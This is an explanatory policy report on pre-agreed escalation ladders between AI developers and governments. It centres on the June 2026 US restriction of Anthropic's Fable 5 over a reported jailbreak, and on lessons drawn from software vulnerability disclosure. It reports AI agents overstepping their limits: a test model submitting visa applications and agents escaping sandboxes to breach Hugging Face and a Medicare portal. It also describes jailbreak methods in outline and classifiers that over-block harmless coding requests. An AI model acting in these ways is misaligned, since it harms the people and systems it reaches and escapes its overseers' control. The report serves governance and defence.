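# Pre-agreed escalation ladders between AI developers and governments for safety discoveries

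## What is an escalation ladder, and what would it cover?

An escalation ladder is an agreement, made in advance, about how two or more parties will handle problems of differing seriousness. A ladder between an AI developer and a government would sort discoveries about AI models by severity and specify for each level whom the developer must tell, how soon, and what each side then does. These discoveries, or "findings", include ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous help, dangerous abilities that turn up in testing, the theft of a model, and AI systems that act outside their operators' control.

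Parts of such a ladder exist in statutes, company policies and voluntary guidance. But when the US government restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported way to bypass its protections, there was no agreed scale for judging how serious the problem was.

### The parts of a ladder

A full ladder has six parts, illustrated here with a hypothetical company that runs a dam above a town and has agreed with the county on what happens if the wall begins to leak.

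| Part | What the two sides settle | The dam |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The observable fact that starts the process | Seepage through the wall doubles within a day |
| Severity tier | How serious the fact is, on a scale both sides accept | Tier 2 of 3: damage, but no sign of collapse |
| Notification deadline | The time allowed between a defined starting event and the report | Two hours from the gauge reading |
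| Recipient | The office that takes the report | The county's emergency duty officer |
| Response | What each side then does | The company lowers the water; the county puts crews on standby |
| Step-down rule | The condition that ends the emergency measures | Normal seepage for three days, confirmed by an outside engineer |

The trigger is a gauge reading rather than a flood, so the county hears while there is still time to act. The two hours start at the reading. If they started when the company decided the reading was serious, the company could extend the deadline by deciding slowly. The step-down rule helps both sides because an operator who knows how an alarm ends has less reason to delay raising it.

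Governments sometimes ask for a few of these parts without the others. On October 4, 2026, the US president created a White House body for AI called the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). (A September order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, as their term for AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).) Within a week, the Force's leaders told all AI companies to disclose incidents "immediately" and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the full statement and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement sets a deadline and outlines a response, but it has no tiers, so a bogus entry in a web form and a stolen model carry the same duty. It also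 does not define when a case is closed.

### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define the category by the computing power used in training. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their skill at cyber operations. The order could therefore cover a model trained with too little computing power to meet the usual legal definition.

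Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse, limit who may use it, and review past usage for patterns of misuse. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", the material that a classifier lets through by a small mistake is mostly harmless, but ordinary users, especially programmers, have some harmless requests blocked.

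A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak gets only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely jailbreak-proof. The Washington think tank CNAS explains why in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Models learn from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. Better examples make the learned boundary more accurate but never exact, so some requests will always fall on the wrong side. Developers can still make those requests very hard to find. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one of its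 defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. A month later the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, developed a stronger method of attack. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results concern different companies' defences, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the advantage can shift quickly between attackers and defenders.

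If testers will always find some jailbreak in every model, the ladder's trigger for emergency measures has to depend on what a jailbreak lets people do. If the existence of any jailbreak were enough, the emergency would never end.

### Four kinds of finding

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak is a *vulnerability in safeguards*. Nobody had been harmed, and the people who found it worked for a government. The developer can usually repair such a flaw, at least in part, so the sensible trigger for escalation is a confirmed demonstration that the bypass works, plus an assessment of what it adds to the tools attackers already have. Secrecy also matters, because a report that leaks before the repair is finished reveals the method to attackers.

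A *dangerous capability found in testing* can warrant escalation even when nothing has malfunctioned. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. This skill was not a fault to patch, since defenders can use it too, and Anthropic released the model only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Because there is no accident to respond to, the trigger for escalation has to be a test result. In their own policies, developers call such a trigger a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become due. The trigger is most useful if it brings in the government before release, while access is still easy to limit.

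In a *near miss*, something goes wrong but damage does not follow. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An official cited by Curi and colleagues said that the department processed none of them and that no system was compromised. That looks like a near miss, yet the Super Intelligence Force called the episodes Anthropic had disclosed "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems and demanded remedies. Two parties can put the same event on different rungs, which is a reason to define the rungs in advance. Because a near miss causes little or no damage, its severity is better judged by whether a control or luck stopped the event, and whether other developers' models could do the same thing.

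The last kind is an *incident with harm*. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from the isolated environments meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mehta (2026) sees the case in *Out of Bounds* as evidence of deep flaws in both frontier developers' security practices and the regulation around them. The incident itself can be the trigger, but someone must still decide how much harm counts. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the break-in arguably fell outside the European Union's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious damage to property.

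Harm does not work as the only trigger for escalation, as the theft of a model's weights shows. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. The damage may come months later, in a place the developer cannot see. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* therefore has a short list of cases for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: stolen weights, loss of control by the developer, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper's reasoning is that the time to intervene is short and no single party sees the whole path from the event to the harm.

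A single trigger based on the model's behaviour has the opposite gap. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition doesn't require harm, so it could cover the visa applications as well as the Hugging Face break-in. But "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do, so a jailbreak would not count, however serious. A worrying test result would not count either.

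### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often expect one arrangement to do several jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes three in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange, in all directions, of knowledge that may prevent later problems, and it depends on trust. *Incident reporting* starts when a specific event meets set criteria and goes only from the company to an authority, usually because a law or agreement requires it. *Incident response* means containing the problem and recovering from it in real time. The company's own teams lead the response, and government agencies join in serious cases.

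A ladder mainly covers reporting and response, and each rung pairs a notice with the actions that follow it. It also defines in advance which cases count as "serious" and therefore involve government, a question the Forum leaves open.

The Forum warns against several ways of mixing up the jobs. If sharing a concern with its peers exposes a company to a formal reporting duty, it will share less. A duty to report also doesn't ensure that anyone is able to act on the reports. Deadlines that assume the company has already worked out the cause can lead to hasty and unreliable accounts. That last warning is fair, but it is a reason to send a brief first notice and a fuller report later, not to stay silent until the inquiry ends. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta recount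 that the company later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The Forum's position on near misses is more open to dispute. It would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad compulsory triggers bury important signals and discourage candour. The danger of overload is real, but the Forum's members are the companies that would bear the duties. As of May, their sharing scheme ran only among themselves, with government partners left for later. A near miss reported through it would reach a company's competitors but no public authority. A ladder could address both concerns with a bottom rung that has a government recipient, no penalty and a generous deadline.

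### Who would receive a report

Five public bodies come up again and again as recipients:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements; NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page under the body's new name, describes it as industry's primary contact in the US government.
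- The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models the June order covers, and its Super Intelligence Security Center, as NSA (2026) announced, helped to write the October practices.
- UK AISI looks for flaws in frontier models itself, so it is often the finder as well as a recipient.
- The EU AI Office receives the reports of serious incidents that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.
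- California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of "critical safety incidents", the state's legal term for what frontier developers must report under its 2025 law, SB 53. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in carrying out that law to matter well beyond the state.

An American developer with a worrying jailbreak can thus report it to several offices, and the Super Intelligence Force has added another. The office best able to check a finding may also lack the power to act on it. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run one standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity. The proposal does not specify which of the two agencies would receive the reports.

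### Why agree in advance, and what could go wrong

The simplest argument for settling these matters early is that it saves time in a crisis. An organisation that first has to find the right official, explain what a classifier is and negotiate confidentiality has less time for the repair. The Frontier Model Forum holds that organisations with rehearsed procedures and existing contacts respond better than those that build them under pressure. It offers no data from AI to support this claim, but the claim is hardly controversial.

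Predictability matters to both developers and governments. After the June restriction, Anthropic complained that developers had no common standard for which findings to fix first, and that governments had none for when to act. A company has a motive to report late if it does not know whether a report will lead to a phone call or a ban, while officials who cannot tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one have reason to assume the worst.

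Agreeing in advance also reduces bargaining when each side has most to gain from it. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he describes developers who listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to make repairs and do not promise to act. This is one organisation's experience, and outside testers have reasons to want their findings rated as severe. A severity scale that both sides accepted before either knew whose model was at fault would limit testers' exaggeration as much as developers' reluctance.

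The main worry is that the parties will fix rules too early for a technology that changes by the month. An agreement written in January 2026, just after testers failed to find a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, might have treated finding one as a rare emergency. By April, finding one took six hours. A jailbreak's severity can also change even if the flaw doesn't. If it is serious because it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, it becomes less serious once weaker or freely available models offer the same help. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out their October practices.

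Waiting carries risks too, since the Forum expects today's norms to be hard to revise once a major incident forces decisions under pressure. The recipient, the event that triggers the reporting deadline and the contents of a first notice depend little on what current models can do, so they will go out of date more slowly than the boundaries between tiers, which depend on it heavily. The monthly meetings that CNAS suggests between CAISI, the NSA and developers could provide evidence for adjusting those boundaries. Because adjustable boundaries invite lobbying, the agreement would also have to set dates for revising them. Otherwise the parties would end up revising them during a case, with a particular company's model at stake.

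## What happened in June 2026, when no ladder existed?

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government had no ladder agreed in advance, so they had to decide during the case how serious a jailbreak was, who should judge it, what the company had to do and when the restriction would end. This took them 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer anywhere could use the two models concerned.

### From release to restoration

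On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its trusted partners in Project Glasswing. The two share an underlying model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from accessing the hacking skill of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that testers in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks for simpler tasks but no universal one.

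UK AISI got further. On release day Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack models to find weaknesses), wrote that he and a colleague had got malicious answers to single questions from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days of work, they could sometimes get the model to carry out malicious actions in several steps. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes the claim of "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak".

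Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 in the same week. Its researchers found prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

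On Friday, June 12, after several tense phone calls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern and required a government licence before any foreign national could access either model. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both off worldwide.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, in a letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic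 was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter concerned only foreign nationals, but many of them work in American offices. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". For example, releasing it to a Canadian programmer in Seattle counts as an export to Canada.

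To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check each user's nationality in real time, and it had no reliable way to do so. The order took effect at once and covered the company's own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, such as coding tools and automated agents, with no individual logging in. Since the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, switching the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply. It also met officials' request, made earlier that day, that Anthropic take the model down.

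The letter rested on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a specific company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited this risk but gave no specific facts to support it.

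Both provisions fit the case poorly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The law firm also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict every foreigner.

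Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can use the model's answers to train another, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

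The choice of law also shaped the remedy. Export controls govern who may receive something, so the order cut off users but did not change the behaviour Amazon had reported.

### What officials asked for, and how long Anthropic had

Both sides agree that officials called Anthropic on Friday, that they wanted Fable 5 off the market at least until Anthropic had fixed it, and that Anthropic did not withdraw it before the letter came. Much of the rest is in dispute. White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's version publicly, writing that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios, Reuters, Fortune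 and Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

| Question | Officials and people close to them | People close to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the government ask for? | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take the models down within 90 minutes |
| When did the talks start? | Early on Friday, and they lasted for hours | With a call at 1 p.m. that gave no details of the threat |
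| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, it brushed the concerns aside | No, it never refused to fix anything |
| Could officials reach Amodei? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Had the government accepted the release? | It had told Anthropic that this would be the first test of the June 2 executive order | It knew the date and did not object; by one account it approved |

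If the first call came at 1 p.m., the deadline expired at 2:30 and the letter arrived nearly three hours after that. By the officials' account, the company had most of a working day. Either way, Anthropic had little chance of repairing the model in time, since the classifier that later resolved the matter appeared only when the controls were lifted 18 days later. In practice, officials were asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it had to decide within hours without having seen any written evidence from the government.

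It is also unclear how much the jailbreak influenced the decision. Herrera and Nolan describe months of ill feeling. Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025 for advocating AI regulation, and a public quarrel over military use of its models followed. Trust fell further when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the administration had already approved. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access with it. Amazon may not have acted on its own initiative, as an unnamed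 source told Politico that the government had asked it for feedback on the model.

The Commerce Department has since denied that Jassy's warning decided the matter. Its export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true, but the letter arrived about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time to evaluate the jailbreak itself.

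### How serious was the jailbreak?

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If they were right, anyone who learned the method could use Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5, and an emergency order would be easy to defend. Sacks stressed that the warning came from a highly credible partner that both sides trusted. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said promptly fixing the problem or pausing would have avoided the whole affair.

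Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its first statement, it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic did not mention the code for exploiting one of them in that statement, but included it in a fuller account on June 30. By then it had repeated the work on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin.

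This comparison is the best public evidence on the question, although the company with the most to lose carried it out. It has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral choice, but she has long experience in the field and had advised on an international export control agreement. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported that the abilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. The officials who made the stronger claim offered no test result to support it.

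The government's worry still had a reasonable basis. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that a model with Mythos-level skills is a foreseeable danger to national security if people can easily get past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers showed what their method produced on the tasks they tried, but it may have been able to produce more. Showing that weaker models can do the same tasks doesn't establish what the method would produce on harder ones. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its known output, while officials judged it by the skill behind the safeguards. Both measures are defensible, but they lead to very different ratings, and the two sides had never agreed which to use.

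The UK AISI result makes the government's response look more arbitrary. Three days before the order, a government's own testers reported malicious actions in several steps, which sound worse than routine code review. Yet the finding that reached the cabinet was Amazon's, and The Stack could not establish whether the British work played any part. Davies's description is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim on June 12 that every jailbreak disclosed to it was either benign or minor. At launch, the company had called the tasks involved in known jailbreaks mostly simple and given encrypting files on a remote server as an example. Encrypting someone's files can be harmless or part of a ransomware attack, so the rating of even this task depends on the severity scale used.

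CAISI could have given a more neutral verdict. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested its safeguards, both as they were in June and after the repair, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's account and not a published CAISI finding. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that had prompted an emergency order from the same department. Both judgements can be right, since strong safeguards may still have a flaw, but then the seriousness of the flaw matters most.

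### Which parts of a ladder were missing

The government had tested the safeguards before launch and knew the release date, and CAISI had been working with developers for some time. But there was no agreement on how to use these arrangements to decide what to do about a finding made after release.

On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) reads almost like a list of what a ladder would have contained. It asked what standards and evidence the department had applied and whether it had tested other models in the same way, which amounted to asking for the trigger and the severity tier. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but officials had never said beforehand whether one would be acceptable.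 An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but only after the order had been issued.

The members also wanted to know when the government first raised its concern, through what channel, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. Amazon told Anthropic quickly, but nobody had agreed whether Anthropic then had to report the finding to the government, or by when, so officials heard about it from a third party on an unrelated call. A deadline running from Amazon's report would have given Anthropic a reason to send its own assessment first. The only time limit was the 90 minutes, which officials improvised that day.

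The warning also had no proper recipient. Bessent took it, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that the Treasury secretary does not directly oversee AI testing. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relays an account in which President Trump approved the restriction soon after officials had decided on it. Kessler later said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not have to sign off. A technical claim went from a company's chief executive to the top of the government in about a day. It isn't clear that any specialist office tried to reproduce the jailbreak along the way, including the obvious candidate, CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's own department.

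Officials had no prepared response between a telephone request and a worldwide licence requirement. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass, so Amazon's jailbreak was irrelevant to it. The fear of diversion to foreign intelligence services might justify including Mythos 5, but that was a separate concern, which officials could have addressed with a vetted list of users. With agreed tiers, officials would have had to say which problem they were trying to solve.

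The lack of a step-down rule probably did the most to prolong the episode. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). People cited by Fortune (2026) said officials had told Anthropic they would lift it once the company addressed their security concerns, but that condition gave no clear test for when it had been met. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. In the partial approval of June 26, Lutnick cited "significant progress", Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards, and his own finding that appropriate safeguards were in place for trusted partners. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time. It was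 unclear how Anthropic had met the original concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The House members had asked for the criteria, the timetable and the name of the decision-maker.

### Did the order work anyway?

There is a fair case that it did. On June 12 Anthropic was telling officials that the jailbreak revealed no flaw in its safeguards. By June 30 it had trained a classifier to stop the jailbreak, promised the government earlier access to new models and begun drafting a severity scale with other companies. A Commerce Department spokesman boasted of how much the government had done "in just two weeks". In September Lutnick said that the administration now trusted the company because "they've done what we asked", in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Kessler saw a wider benefit, because other developers now know that the department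 can restrict their models if they ignore the voluntary process.

The order prompted Anthropic to act, but it is much less clear whether it made anyone safer. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases (a few news reports said 99.9%). It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic has not said how many more. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. So if Anthropic's evidence is right, the classifier made the model less helpful to programmers while barely hindering attackers. The fix is more valuable if the technique could have reached Mythos-level skills, but officials have not shown that it could.

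The repair did not require a shutdown either. Amazon had already reported the technique to Anthropic, which could have trained the classifier while the model stayed online, with or without a temporary block on a wider range of cyber requests. Anthropic might not have done so without pressure, since it regarded the behaviour as low-risk. That is an argument for an enforceable deadline to respond, but it doesn't justify taking the model away from everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the return of both models largely restored the position from before the order.

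The shutdown also hindered security work. The Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws in their own systems. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that UK AISI could not help Anthropic fix its safeguards while the ban on foreigners lasted. The order locked out some of the people best placed to find the next jailbreak. Moussouris also objects to the stricter safeguards, arguing that "trigger-happy guardrails" hinder defenders while adversaries carry on.

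The effect on candour may last longer. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Companies that find flaws in each other's models have a similar reason to hesitate to report them. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues were joking that their employer had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others were sorry they never got to use Fable 5.

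## What can be borrowed from the way software flaws are disclosed?

In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a weakness in another company's product and told that company privately, as security professionals expect of each other. The software industry has an established routine for such cases, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a flaw in confidence, the vendor gets time to repair it, and then they publish. The routine settles in advance some questions that Anthropic and the government had to argue over, such as who receives the report and how long it stays secret. But it was designed for flaws that the vendor can remove, and developers can rarely remove a jailbreak completely.

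### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a home router lets strangers in without a password. She can write to the manufacturer herself or ask a coordinator to help. The best-known coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such reports since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes the work as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

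If she reports the router to CERT/CC on March 1, its staff check whether the report is correct and decide whether to take the case, a step called triage. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept it, they contact the manufacturer, which should acknowledge the message. Without an acknowledgement, the researcher can't tell whether anyone is working on the problem. In its reward programme for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days.

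The embargo, the period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, starts with the first attempt to reach the manufacturer and typically lasts 45 days. In this case it would end on April 15. During the embargo, the manufacturer writes and tests a patch, with help from CERT/CC if necessary. Other companies that build the same code into their products receive the patch privately. One or two weeks before the embargo ends, CERT/CC shows the manufacturer and the researcher a draft of its public notice. The flaw also gets an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software flaws. On the agreed day, CERT/CC, the manufacturer and the researcher can each publish an account of the flaw that tells router owners how to protect themselves.

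The deadline puts pressure on manufacturers to act. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, publication normally goes ahead after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, so a manufacturer can't prevent it by staying silent. CERT/CC reasons that a shorter deadline would not make a large organisation work faster, and that researchers who see no prospect of publication often go public themselves to force a repair. It shortens the period if attackers are already using the flaw and extends it if the repair requires changing a technical standard. Other organisations commonly allow 90 days, and the security firm VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, last revised in March 2026, allows 120.

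CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosure, publishes flaws without waiting for everyone to agree on how bad they are. If a vendor disputes its assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too. A researcher who reports a flaw to CERT/CC can still disclose it herself whenever she likes.

The disclosure routine does not include a decision by a public authority. CERT/CC may warn operators of critical infrastructure before publication, but nobody in the process decides whether the affected product stays on sale. Governments have mostly encouraged the practice from outside. In July 2026, US, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly published guidance for vendors on running a disclosure programme, including template wording to protect researchers from legal action (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

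### Europe's reporting deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds a legal duty to tell the authorities. Since September 11, 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report severe incidents that affect a product's security and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The official text on EUR-Lex sets three stages for these reports.

| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident | Main contents |
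|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Countries where the product is available; for an incident, whether the company suspects a malicious act |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | General nature of the problem, steps taken so far, steps users can take |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification | Severity, impact and repairs; for an incident, the likely cause |

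The first two deadlines run from the same moment and fall 48 hours apart. The early warning requires very little information, and the company has weeks to work out the cause, which addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry about hasty accounts. The Act also counts an incident as severe if it is *capable* of compromising important data or functions, so a company can't wait for confirmed harm before reporting.

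The trigger for reporting vulnerabilities is weaker. Recital 68, an explanatory passage that Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) reprints beside the article, describes an actively exploited vulnerability as a case where the manufacturer "establishes" that a malicious actor used the flaw to cause a breach. The clock therefore starts with the company's own conclusion rather than with a gauge reading like the dam's.

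The same recital exempts flaws that people find through good-faith testing. If the Act's rules had applied to Fable 5, Amazon's discovery would have created a duty to tell an authority only if Anthropic had established that an attacker was using the technique. That rule is reasonable for routers, because manufacturers fix many flaws that nobody ever exploits. For frontier models, it would exclude the findings that governments most want to hear about early, so a ladder for AI would also have to cover severe flaws that only testers have used.

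The Act does allow such findings to be reported voluntarily. Anyone may report a vulnerability or a near miss without taking on additional obligations. This is close to the penalty-free bottom rung that an AI ladder could offer. However, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), the EU's online platform will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase.

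A company files each mandatory report once, with the national incident response team of the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally sees it at the same time. The national team then forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available. Companies with no main establishment in the EU must work down a list of criteria to find the right country. A company that picks the wrong team may have to file again, which is risky with a 24-hour deadline. Registration is less likely to delay a report, because a representative still waiting for approval can file up to 20 notifications on the platform.

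The rules on secrecy may be the most useful part for AI. In exceptional circumstances, the first team can delay forwarding a report if it immediately tells ENISA the reason for the delay and when it expects to forward the report. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA initially learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns and the general nature of the exploit. Similarly, everyone who receives a jailbreak report could learn how serious the jailbreak is, while only some of them receive the prompt that makes it work.

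### How a model differs from a router

A good patch fixes a router's flaw without making the router less useful to its owner. Anthropic's June classifier blocked some harmless requests from programmers, and poor engineering doesn't fully explain why. Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Only the person's identity and authorisation distinguish this work from a crime, and a classifier can't verify either from the request. Anthropic also expects some jailbreaks to exploit an ability so basic to the model that a repair will take a long time.

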